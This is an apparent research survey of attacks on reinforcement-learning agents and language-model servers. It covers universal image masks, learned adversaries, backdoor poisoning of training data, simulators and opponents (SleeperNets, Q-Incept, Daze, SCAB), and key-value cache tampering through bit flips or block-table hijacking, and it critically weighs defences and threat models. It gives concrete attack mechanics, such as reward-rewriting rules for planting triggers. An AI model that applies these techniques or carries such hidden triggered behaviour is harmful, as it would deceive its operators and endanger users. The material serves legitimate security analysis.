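The return in Pong is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and the game ends when one side has 21. The agent won every point when unattacked and lost every point under UAP-S. Random noise had no significant effect, so the damage comes from the mask's specific pattern. OSFW is the only one of the five attacks that misses the time limit. Its attacker must either freeze the game for several seconds or let about a hundred states pass before the perturbation is ready.

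The masks were less efficient against simulated walking robots, where attacks needed an ε of around 0.2 to be effective. Tekgul and Marchal computed these masks from the agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. Making the critic's prediction worse does not always change what the robot does.

### Three defences

Tekgul and Marchal tested two existing defences and proposed one of their own. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the agent's actions. If the policy evaluates the predicted frame differently enough from the real one, the agent acts on the prediction. SA-MDP training, named after the state-adversarial Markov decision process, penalises the policy if a small change to its input changes its output.

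| Attack on Pong | No defence, ε = 0.01 | Visual Foresight, ε = 0.01 | SA-MDP, ε = 0.01 | SA-MDP, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | 21.0 | −20.5 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 21.0 | −20.6 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 21.0 | −20.6 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |

Visual Foresight restored a perfect score against FGSM but did not help against either version of OSFW. Tekgul and Marchal call it effective against UAP-S, which seems generous for an average return of 0.7, roughly a draw. It may do poorly against these attacks because it predicts the current frame from earlier ones. If the earlier frames all contain the same mask, the prediction may contain it too and therefore match the altered frame.

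SA-MDP training gave complete protection at ε = 0.01 and almost none at 0.02. The method's inventors supplied the agents, which they had trained at ε = 1/255 (about 0.004). Training at larger values had produced agents that played poorly. Protection declined more gradually in the road-crossing game Freeway, where SA-MDP agents scored 30 without an attack and still scored about 21 at ε = 0.05, compared with close to zero for undefended agents.

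Tekgul and Marchal's own defence, AD3, monitors the agent's actions and ignores the images. In normal play some actions tend to follow others, and an attack disturbs this pattern. AD3 learns from unattacked games how likely each action is to follow another. In later games it raises an alarm if the agent's pattern of actions differs too much from the learned one for too long.

In Pong, AD3 detected all five attacks without a false alarm. It ignores the first 400 steps of a game there, when the statistics are still unstable. It was less reliable in Freeway, where attacked agents sometimes changed their actions only a little. It also did worse in Breakout, because attacked agents lost too quickly for a pattern to emerge.

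Detecting an attack does not restore the agent's play. Tekgul and Marchal suggest suspending the game when AD3 detects an attack, and they count a suspended game as one the agent did not lose. Hussenot and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent under attack cannot always stop and may have to keep choosing actions. A car at speed on a motorway, for example, cannot simply stop. Tekgul and Marchal also acknowledge that an attacker could evade AD3 by striking less often, though this would do less damage, or by steering the agent with a few well-timed changes. They did not test AD3 against CopyCAT, whose victim plays like a competent agent.

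### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

CopyCAT and the universal masks are particular attacks, and a better one might exist under the same restriction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed how to search for the best one. If the agent's policy is fixed and has no memory, finding the most damaging way to alter its observations is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's action is the change to the observation, its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, and its environment consists of the agent and the agent's own environment.

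The problem can be solved exactly in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid traps. The agent follows a perfect policy stored as a table. The attacker can only make the agent's position appear one cell off, but this is enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly. The agent has no neural network that could misread its input, so the failure shows that even a perfect policy can fail badly when its observations are slightly false.

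The optimal attack can't be computed exactly for larger tasks, so Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the attacker and put "optimal" in quotation marks. They tested it on simulated robots whose observations are lists of numbers about the body, such as joint angles. Without an attack, a four-legged robot called Ant received an average reward of 5,687. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, and the robot nearly stopped moving. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

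This attacker doesn't need the network's weights, but has to run the agent for a great many trial episodes and see the rewards. Someone who owns a copy of the robot or a good simulator could do that, but it is hardly possible against a single machine in someone else's factory.

The researchers also asked whether memory helps an agent withstand false observations. In principle it should, because an agent that remembers its past positions and actions can recognize an implausible observation. In the grid world, a policy with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the attacker's effect. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They trained some agents normally and others against a learned attacker that improved alongside them. The figures below are the lowest average rewards under six kinds of attack.

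| Task | No memory, normal training | LSTM, normal training | No memory, trained against attacker | LSTM, trained against attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

With normal training, the LSTM made little difference, and it did worse on HalfCheetah. Among agents trained against an attacker, those with an LSTM did better on all four tasks, although rewards varied too much between episodes for the HalfCheetah difference to mean much. Memory seems to help only if training has taught the agent to use it against false observations. This conclusion is tentative because the proof that the best attack can be found this way assumes an agent without memory, so the LSTM agents' scores may be further from their true worst case.

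### Agents with a recurrent latent state

By 2026 researchers had moved on to agents built around world models, networks that learn to predict how the environment will change. A prominent example, DreamerV3, keeps a recurrent hidden state, here called the latent state, and updates it at each step using the last action and the new image. One part of the network chooses actions from this state, and another, the critic, predicts future reward from it. An altered image can therefore affect later decisions through the latent state after the agent stops receiving it. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such agents, adds that an altered image can also distort the futures the agent predicts when planning.

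These newer studies keep the restriction that Hussenot and colleagues argued for. In *WMAttack* (2026), for example, the attacker may alter images but not the environment, the rewards, the network's parameters or the training data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state in *CIVA* that their attacker cannot touch DreamerV3's recurrent latent state, but they let it read the network's weights and compute gradients through the network.

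Wang and colleagues argue that the latent state smooths out unrelated changes to single frames, so an attacker has to push it in a consistent direction. Their attack, CIVA, starts with a recording of normal play. For each of 600 frames, they compute the image change that most reduces the critic's prediction of future reward. Each change has 12,288 numbers, one for each colour value in a 64 × 64 image, but the 600 changes resemble one another. Singular value decomposition extracts 32 basic patterns that account for most of them. During the attack, CIVA searches only for combinations of these patterns, and blends each frame's combination with the previous one so that the image doesn't flicker.

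They allowed changes of up to 24 brightness levels per pixel value and began each attack at step 200. For comparison, they ran five earlier methods, including a fixed universal mask modelled on Tekgul and Marchal's.

| Task | Reward without attack | Fixed universal mask | CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (simulated robot) | 952.25 | 730.86 | 703.97 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| Crafter (survival game) | 10.10 | 7.10 | 7.10 |

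The fixed mask did almost as much damage as CIVA on the walker and the same damage in Crafter. It was weak only in Pong, where it lowered DreamerV3's score by three points, whereas the DQN agent had lost everything to masks with a budget about a ninth as large. This might mean that a recurrent latent state offers some protection, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. DreamerV3 is a different kind of agent, it played 200 steps undisturbed, and Wang and colleagues computed the mask by a different procedure.

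Those undisturbed steps also make the attacks look weaker than they are. If the walker earns reward at a steady rate, it collects about a fifth of its usual total before the attack begins. The 26% loss that Wang and colleagues report for CIVA is then about a third of the reward the attack could affect.

Their tests of CIVA's components support part of the explanation. A fresh search over all 12,288 values at every frame reduced the walker's reward by only 12.6%, and 32 random patterns reduced it by 6.9%, so the choice of patterns matters a great deal. Blending each frame's changes with the last did not strengthen the attack. The reward fell by 26.8% without blending, slightly more than with it, so blending serves to conceal the attack.

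Other results in the paper are less convincing. Wang and colleagues report that searching 32 patterns is about ten times faster per frame than searching the whole image. But in their equations, each step of the search still computes a gradient for every pixel value, which is normally the part that takes the most computation. They also say the results are averages over five games, one per random seed, yet every Pong score is a whole number, which is unlikely for so many averages of five. The tables give no measure of variation, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

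*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes an attack that alters the image so that the agent's encoder, which converts images into latent values, produces values close to those of a different situation. The agent then plans as if it were in that situation. An attacker who can do this reliably has some of the benefits of write access without having it, because they can choose roughly what the agent's internal state represents, within the limits of what a small change to the image can achieve.

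### What these attackers still need

The universal masks, CIVA and the main form of CopyCAT all require read access to the network's weights. When a developer publishes a trained model, anyone can read its weights without being able to change the deployed copy. Tekgul and Marchal downloaded the walking-robot agents they attacked from a public repository. For a private model, the attacker would have to steal the weights or find a substitute.

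Hussenot and colleagues tried the second option in a preliminary test on Air Raid. Their attacker had four other agents trained with the victim's algorithm, DQN, and computed 100 candidate masks for each action against random mixtures of the four. The attacker then tried the candidates on the victim and kept the best one for each action. In these trials, the three older frames in each stack also carried masks, as they would in a real attack. The selected masks worked, though less well than masks computed from the victim's own weights.

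This attacker still has considerable access. They need to know the victim's training algorithm, train several agents on the same game, and submit many test images to the victim to see which actions it chooses. Hussenot and colleagues doubted that masks for specific actions would transfer easily, because two agents trained the same way can divide up the same situations very differently.

Results from robotics suggest that how well a perturbation transfers depends heavily on the pair of models. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) computed universal perturbations on one type of imitation-trained robot policy and applied them to others. In a task called Square, a basic policy succeeded 64% of the time under random noise, but only 4% of the time under a perturbation computed on a diffusion policy, a more elaborate type. A perturbation computed on the basic policy had almost no effect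 on the diffusion policy, which succeeded 93% of the time, against 96% under random noise.

The precomputed attacks also require the attacker to observe the agent beforehand. CopyCAT uses 10,000 observations, Tekgul and Marchal's masks use one recorded game, and CIVA uses a recording of several hundred frames. These observations are easy to collect from a game or a published simulator. For a deployed robot, the attacker would need recordings from the robot's camera, and Wang and colleagues note that CIVA's patterns may need recomputing if the robot's surroundings change substantially.

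Finally, the attacker must control the images pixel by pixel, usually at every step. CopyCAT's attacker must intercept each frame, consult the target policy, and add the right mask before the frame reaches the agent, which is not possible with a sticker on a road sign. UAP-O is closer to a physical attack because its mask never changes, but the mask must still line up exactly with the pixels.

The point at which the attacker intervenes also matters. Tekgul and Marchal added their masks inside the agent's software, after it had converted each frame to grey and shrunk it from 210 × 160 to 84 × 84 pixels, but before the frame reached the agent's memory. An attacker on the camera cable would have to alter the full-size colour frame so that the desired mask remained after the conversion. That is probably possible, since the conversion is simple and known, but their experiments did not test it.

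## What changes when the attacker can edit the experience an agent learns from?

An attacker who can edit an agent's training data only has to act while the agent is learning, whereas one who alters incoming frames has to keep doing so for as long as they want to control it. The false data change the network's weights, and the owner then deploys the agent with those weights.

Most of this research concerns backdoors. A backdoored agent behaves normally until it observes a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, and then takes an action the attacker also chose. In an Atari game the trigger can be a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, give the attacker two aims:

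- make π⁺(δ(s), a⁺) as large as possible
- make |V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π)| as small as possible

Both are averages over states s, where δ(s) is the state with the trigger added and a⁺ is the target action. The policy π⁺ is trained on altered data, and π is trained on clean data. V is a policy's expected future reward when there is no trigger. If the attacker achieves the second aim, an owner who tests the agent on its normal task will find nothing wrong.

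The attacker still has to show the agent the trigger later, but doesn't need the agent's weights or a fresh calculation to do it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes printable triggers tested on a real TurtleBot3 robot. It also notes that a real-world attacker can usually alter only some of a robot's inputs, so a printed pattern may change the camera image but not the other sensor readings.

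### Editing a step as it happens, or afterwards

To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to make the target action look rewarding whenever the trigger is present. TrojDRL, a 2019 attack, does this in the inner loop of training, where the agent observes, acts and receives a reward. The attacker sees each state before the agent does and decides whether to add the trigger. They then replace the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. They do all this without knowing how the episode will end.

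SleeperNets works in the outer loop, where the learning algorithm uses finished episodes to improve the policy. The agent first plays a whole episode undisturbed. The attacker then reads the trajectory, edits a small fraction β of its steps, and passes the result back to the training program. DQN stores the edited trajectory in its replay buffer. PPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, uses it directly for the next update.

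An example with invented numbers shows what the edits do. A delivery robot gets a reward of 16 for reaching the customer and none on the way. The attacker wants it to turn right, into the road, when it sees the trigger. Each step's return is its own reward plus half the next step's return (a discount factor γ of 0.5).

| Step | Action | True reward | True return | Attacker's edit | New reward | New return |
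|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward | 0 | 2 | Reward | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Forward | 0 | 4 | Trigger added, reward | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | Forward | 0 | 8 | None | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | Forward | 16 | 16 | None | 16 | 16 |

The new rewards come from two rules in the SleeperNets paper:

new rₜ = 1[aₜ = a⁺] − γV(sₜ₊₁)

new rₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ − γV(δ(sₜ)) + γV(sₜ)

The term 1[aₜ = a⁺] is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. At step 2, the first rule subtracts everything the robot goes on to earn. Going forward at the trigger is therefore worth 0, and turning right is worth 1 even if a lorry then hits the robot. The second rule adjusts step 1 so that its return stays at 2. Without this, the edit would also distort what the robot learns about ordinary situations.

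TrojDRL's fixed rewards would fail here, because going forward would be worth −1 + 4 = 3, while turning right into traffic would be worth only 1. Rathbun and colleagues prove the general point with two small decision problems where fixed rewards fail on one aim or the other, however large the attacker makes the rewards.

The −4 depends on the reward at step 4. An inner-loop attacker at step 2 doesn't yet know whether the delivery will succeed, and it can't change the reward for step 1 because the agent has already received it. An outer-loop attacker knows how the episode ended and can change the rewards for both steps. Strictly, the rules use expected returns, which the attacker estimates from the one finished episode. The robot never saw the trigger in this example. It went forward because the path was clear, and the attacker added the trigger to the record afterwards.

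### SleeperNets and the limits on reward

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on two Atari games, a car-racing game, a simulated robot car, motorway merging and bitcoin trading. They measured success by adding the trigger to every observation in a clean episode and recording how often the agent chose the target action. SleeperNets scored 100% on all six tasks, while a version of TrojDRL with the same access scored 57.2% to 99.8%. The poisoned agents kept at least 96.5% of the normal return on average, although this varied widely between training runs on the robot car.

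The attacker altered as few as 0.001% of steps in Breakout and 0.0006% in bitcoin trading. The rates were this low because the attacker poisoned steps only while the attack's measured success rate was below 100%, which required testing the agent throughout training.

The main limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the false rewards can grow without bound. A follow-up, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025), shows how easy this makes the attack to detect. In Q\*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A one-line range check would catch them, and many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range anyway.

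The new attack, Q-Incept, keeps rewards within the range the attacker has already seen and compensates by also rewriting actions. In the delivery example, the attacker would change step 2 to show that the robot saw the trigger, turned right and earned 16, and would leave the successful delivery in place. The record would then credit the right turn with an outcome that going forward produced. The matching correction to step 1 would be −8, which is out of range, so that reward stays at 0. To find suitable steps, the attacker trains their own Q-network on the agent's experience and looks for moments when the agent did much better or worse than expected.

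All three attacks in this table had to respect the reward limits.

| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (robot car) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
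| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

SleeperNets' perfect record depended on unlimited rewards. Q-Incept also has weaknesses. It needed to poison one step in ten to reach 61.6% success on Highway Merge, and its success on CAGE-2 fell to 30.6% when the attacker poisoned half as many steps. Breakout seems easy for any attacker, probably because a single wrong move there rarely matters.

Changing actions turned out to be essential when rewards were limited. Without action changes, Q-Incept's success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. The SleeperNets paper had called these changes unnecessary and said they required a stronger attacker.

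*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness: a false reward that works on one task often fails on another. Its attacker monitors the replay buffer during training, raising the false reward when the agent is not learning the backdoor and lowering it when the agent's normal performance drops. Across 11 tasks, single backdoors worked 85.0% of the time on average, compared with 57.6% for TrojDRL's fixed rewards. With several backdoors in one agent, UNIDOOR's average fell to 67.7%.

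### Do both loops need the same access?

The SleeperNets paper claims that an outer-loop attack requires "the same level of adversarial access" as an inner-loop one, and the Q-Incept paper repeats this. The claim depends on the SleeperNets threat model, which assumes that the attacker has already broken into the computer on which the agent is training and can see every state, action and reward there. Such an attacker can edit a trajectory after the episode as easily as during it.

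But an inner-loop attacker doesn't need access to that computer. The environment sends the agent a state at every step, and whoever supplies the environment can alter that state before the agent receives it. An outer-loop attacker has to change data that the training program has already stored. Hussenot and colleagues made the same distinction between altering a frame when it arrives and rewriting it in memory.

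Rathbun, the lead author of both papers, has since taken a different view. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that outer-loop attacks need a more pervasive attacker, "often requiring malware with RAM level access". This seems more accurate, because the original claim holds only for an intruder who is already inside the training machine.

An attacker can also gain access by getting the victim to install malicious code. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) built a malicious version of the rollout buffer, the component that holds recent experience for algorithms such as PPO. It checks for a white pixel in the corner of the image and alters rewards and observations to plant a backdoor. Retraining the agent with the same component doesn't remove the backdoor, because the agent learns it again.

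The malicious buffer in Vyas and colleagues' attack can read and change everything stored in it, much as the SleeperNets attacker can. They say that their attack needs much less privilege than earlier ones, but they have reduced only the difficulty of obtaining that access.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) compares six earlier backdoor attacks and finds that they typically let the attacker read and write the victim's observations, rewards or policy during training. For example, the attacker changes observations and rewards in TrojDRL, and builds the victim's policy directly in BackdooRL. Some of the six restrict what the attacker can do when triggering the backdoor, but still give the attacker full control of training.

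Liu and colleagues argue that anyone with so much access wouldn't need a backdoor. Tekgul and Marchal made a similar argument about attackers who can rewrite a running agent's memory, but the argument is weaker here because access to a training server may last a week, and the agent may then work for years on machines the attacker can't reach. A backdoor lets the attacker keep some control after losing access.

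In the SCAB attack, the attacker supplies a ready-made opponent for the victim to practise against and affects the training only through that opponent's legal moves.

1. The opponent usually plays to win.
2. At random moments it makes the trigger moves. In the experiments these are four steps of doing nothing.
3. It then works out from changes on the screen what the victim did in response.
4. If the victim made the moves the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while and lets the victim score.

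The victim's rewards are therefore genuine, and nobody has tampered with its data. It has learned that a certain response to the trigger is followed by easy points. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) notes that a defender against BackdooRL, which also used an opponent's moves as the trigger, has to recognise a pattern spread over several steps.

When the trigger had a 3% chance of starting, the attack's success depended heavily on the game and on the victim's memory. All the victims received the ten latest frames, and some also had an LSTM. The ranges cover two learning algorithms.

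| Game | Ten frames only | Ten frames and LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 31.4–34.4% | 39.0–48.0% |
| Boxing | 33.8–35.0% | 86.5–91.3% |
| Surround | 53.4–67.3% | 83.2–84.4% |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from one of these twelve combinations. Liu and colleagues suggest that an LSTM makes the victim easier to corrupt because it can connect its response to a much later reward. In the Boxing game with the highest success rate, the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when trigger moves made up 30% of the opponent's play.

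The paper describes the attack as hard to notice during training, and its curves for one Pong agent support this. But another Pong agent, which had no LSTM, scored 15.3 against a normal opponent, compared with 18.9 for an agent trained without the attack. An owner might miss that difference without a clean agent for comparison.

The attacker also has slightly more access than "legal moves only" suggests. The opponent must track its own rewards and switch between behaviours, so the attacker has to supply a program, not just network weights. If the victim runs that program without isolating it, the attacker could do much more than make the opponent play badly.

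### A simulator that never touches the rewards

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* puts the attacker in the company that makes the simulator. Many robotics simulators only take actions and return states, and the customer's code calculates the rewards. This attacker can't read or write rewards, so attacks that rely on false rewards won't work.

The Daze attack relies on random actions being bad in almost any task. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the clean state and continues normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps, and the customer's own reward function penalises the agent for the results. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if acting at random is never a good strategy, the best policy under these conditions always takes the target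 action at the trigger and is also the best policy for the original task.

On three simulated robots, with the trigger in 1% of states, Daze succeeded in 92.4% to 98.5% of cases. Adapted versions of two older attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, reached at most 65.5% and 7.5%. The comparison somewhat favors Daze because the researchers had to adapt the older attacks, which were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions. The trigger was also an extra number appended to the robot's state, which is easier to learn than a pattern in an image.

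Daze did about as well as the older attacks on four Atari games, with success rates between 97.6% and 99.9%. The paper also reports that agents poisoned by Daze played better than those poisoned by other methods, and it gives the poisoning rate as 0.3% throughout. But the four game scores it lists for Q-Incept are identical to those in the earlier paper at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, so the game scores being compared may come from different poisoning rates.

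The researchers also trained agents on simulated depth-camera images and moved them to real robots. One robot was supposed to wait for another at a crossing, but drove into it on seeing the trigger. The other was carrying a ball to a table and turned sharply, dropping the ball. Success in simulation was 92.3% and 93.2%, but for the real robots the paper reports only demonstrations and recorded speeds, not a success rate.

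### Who could hold each kind of access?

| Attack | Can read during training | Can change during training | Who might be in that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | Finished trajectories | Stored states and rewards | Insider, intruder, training provider |
| Q-Incept | Finished trajectories | Stored states, actions and rewards | The same |
| UNIDOOR | The replay buffer | Observations and stored records | The same |
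| Malicious rollout buffer | Everything in the buffer | Everything in the buffer | Supplier of a software library |
| Daze | Actions sent to the simulator | Returned states, and which actions take effect | Supplier of a simulator |
| SCAB | The opponent's view of the game | The opponent's moves | Supplier of another agent |

A company that trains agents for others has all the access in the table, but it has little need for most of these attacks because it controls the finished weights. Vyas and colleagues demonstrate a second attack that plants a backdoor by editing a trained network directly, without any training data. A training provider would have reason to poison the experience mainly if the client was going to inspect the code or repeat the training. Ma and colleagues list outsourced training among their scenarios and assume that the contractor doesn't know the learning algorithm or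 the network's structure, which is hard to picture when the contractor has been hired to do the training.

An insider fits the outer-loop attacks better. An employee may be able to run code on the training server but not to replace the final model, which colleagues might check. With PPO, the insider's code also has to run alongside the training program, because it must make the edits between the end of an episode and the next update. DQN keeps its records longer, which gives the insider more time to edit them.

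Suppliers don't have to break into anything. Vyas and colleagues cite real cases of attackers slipping malicious code into widely used software packages. These cases show that the route exists, but none involved a backdoored reinforcement-learning agent. Liu and colleagues cite audits that found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models, but a vulnerability is not evidence that someone planted a backdoor.

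A supplier also knows less about the victim than an insider does. The maker of a public simulator can't be sure who will train an agent with it, what the agent will be for, or where it will be deployed. To use the backdoor, the maker would have to find one of those agents later and show it the trigger.

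## Can an attacker reach the hidden vectors and caches inside a model?

A running agent holds hidden vectors and caches that it computes from earlier observations and uses again at the next step. An attacker who changes these values can change the agent's behaviour without tampering with its training or its input. This works well in the laboratory, but most of the experiments give the attacker access that an outsider would struggle to get.

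### What the two stores hold

In symbols, a recurrent network updates its hidden state like this:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A change to hₜ₋₁ feeds into hₜ, then into hₜ₊₁, and so on until the agent resets the state, usually at the start of a new game or task. How long the change lasts depends on F. If the network halves its old state at every step, a change of 1 shrinks to about 0.001 in ten steps. If it copies the old state unchanged, the change stays until the reset. The attacker in *CIVA* had no access to this state and could influence it only through images.

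The key-value cache belongs to the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. It is the numerical counterpart of the context window. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer computes a query vector q and combines the stored vectors as

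softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V

where K and V contain the keys and values of the tokens so far and d is the length of a key. The product qKᵀ scores how well each key matches the query, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result is a weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server caches them to avoid computing them again.

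Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 0 after the division by √d. Softmax gives them weights of 88% and 12%. If an attacker alters the first key so that its score drops to −2, the weights reverse and the layer draws mainly on the second token. If the attacker alters a value instead, the weights stay the same, but what the layer takes from that token changes. Neither change alters the conversation's text, so a filter that checks only text cannot detect them.

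Every later token can draw on the altered cache entry. The layers above use the result to compute new entries, so the error also spreads to parts of the cache that the attacker never touched. Servers need most entries for only one request, but they often keep the entries for an opening passage that many requests share, such as the system prompt. If the operator notices the damage, the server can delete the entries and recompute them from the text. An agent can rebuild a recurrent state only if it has kept its past observations.

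### What an opponent gains from read access

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) showed that an attacker can learn to beat a game-playing agent reliably by training against it, using less than 3% of the training steps the victim had needed. That attacker observes only the game. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), Casper, Killian and colleagues also let the attacker observe the victim's internal state.

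The researchers trained 20 victims to play a simulated football game and then trained four kinds of opponent against each. The first was a black-box control. The second also saw the victim's action probabilities and its value estimate (its prediction of future reward). The third saw the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) in the victim's last layer, and the fourth saw everything the second and third did. The value estimate helps because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss, so the opponent can flip the estimate's sign to gauge its own prospects. The action probabilities show what the victim is likely to do next.

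All three white-box opponents did significantly better than the control. The two that saw activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the control did after 50 million. None of the three changed anything inside the victim. With a copy of the victim's weights and access to its observations, they could compute the activations themselves, without a live connection to its memory.

Read access helped less in the other tests. Casper and colleagues trained attackers to make GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produce toxic text by altering its activations. All the attackers, including the controls, could write to the activations, but only the white-box ones could read them. The white-box attackers learned faster, but the two groups ended up about equal. In a simulated running task, practising against a white-box attacker made an agent no more robust than practising against a black-box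 one.

The paper argues that access to hidden vectors and caches mostly favours defenders, since developers can always inspect their own agent and attackers usually can't. That seems right for private models, but when a model is published, attackers can inspect the same internals as the developer.

Reading a key-value cache also threatens privacy. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways an attacker who intercepts a cache can reconstruct what the user typed.

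### Writing directly to the cache

The simplest studies of write access assume the attacker already has it. In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who has compromised the software running the model, or who shares a badly configured server. They altered cached keys in GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma-7B by adding random noise, setting keys to zero or rotating them. On a test that requires finding answers in a passage, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 77.4 to 7.2. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of a sentence fell less, by a little over 23%.

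The evidence that such changes can destabilise an agent's choice of actions is weaker than Hossain and colleagues suggest in their abstract. Success rates did not change in the agent tests, though they applied only mild perturbations there and advise caution about the result. Their tests of three defences are also uninformative, because the perturbations did no harm even without a defence.

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, tried to steer a model rather than disrupt it. They assume an attacker who can read and write the cache while it is in storage or moving between pieces of hardware. They asked four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to explain espresso extraction. Partway through each answer, they overwrote part of the cache with entries from an explanation of how stars evolve.

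The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, all of which overwrote every layer. The number of settings listed implies that 108 runs did so, which would make their success rate about 59%. Some answers switched to stars at once, some switched much later, and others degenerated into repetition. One model wrote at length about supernovae and then finished with a table of espresso variables, apparently because the untouched part of the cache still contained the plan for the table. The experiment used only one question and one target topic, so it can't show how well an attacker could steer a model towards something the user wouldn't notice.

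### Flipping bits in shared hardware

An attacker who lacks permission to write to a cache may still be able to change it by exploiting Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, even if those rows belong to someone else's program. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the same machine.

*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) searches for single bits that, if flipped, would push a model towards a chosen output. The attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights, and looks for vulnerable positions on a public model of the same design. The paper reports success rates near 100% on five open models, but it emulated the bit flips in software. A real attacker would have to flip one particular bit during each request they wanted to affect.

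A shared system prompt is a longer-lasting target. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped single bits in the prompt's cached values. They again did this in software, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. In 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, a flip changed between 20% and 92% of the answers that used the prompt, depending on which of a number's 16 bits they flipped. For 13 of the 16 positions, the altered answers almost always remained coherent. In one, "Helium" became "Oxygen". The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests, and requests with a different system prompt were unaffected.

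An altered answer in this study is any answer that differs from the original, even by one harmless word. Because the flips were at random places, the results show that a fault can go unnoticed but give little evidence about whether an attacker could choose what the model gets wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura proposed a checksum that caught all 120 flips in a test. In April 2026 they offered it to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they considered the attack "not plausible in current deployments".

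Five months later, the same project confirmed a vulnerability that requires much the same attacker. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters the table recording which block of the cache belongs to which request, but not the cached vectors themselves. One wrong number in this table makes the model read another customer's block. An attacker who changes their own entry sees traces of someone else's conversation. In one example, a question about flu drew a reply about another user's stage 2 lung cancer. If the attacker changes the victim's entry instead, the model answers the victim using the attacker's text.

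The leak occurred with emulated faults in all seven models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. The second kind of attack used 248 scenarios based on real patients' messages and replaced each patient's symptoms with a milder complaint. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the question. Language models rated the answers, and their ratings differed considerably. For Llama-3.2-1B, one judge's ratings gave a figure of 5.2% and another's gave 31.9%.

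Wang and colleagues also carried out the attack with real bit flips, which may be why vLLM took it more seriously. They leaked a victim's content in 3 out of 10 attempts and altered a victim's answer in 8 out of 10, with each attempt lasting up to 90 minutes. But the conditions were favourable. They ran a small model on the processor of a desktop computer whose memory they knew to be susceptible, and they paused the model while inducing the faults. They also used a kernel module, which normally takes administrator rights to install, to put the table in a vulnerable spot. Without the module, they succeeded in placing it there in 36 of 302 tries. No one has yet demonstrated the attack as an unprivileged user on a busy server, or on the graphics processors that usually run large models.

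### Contaminating a cache through ordinary requests

*HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the cache. It exploits position-independent reuse, a shortcut that some servers use to save time. Normally, a server reuses cached entries only if everything before them is identical, so they match what it would have computed afresh. With position-independent reuse, the server reuses a passage's entries wherever the passage appears, even though they still depend on what came before it when the server first computed them.

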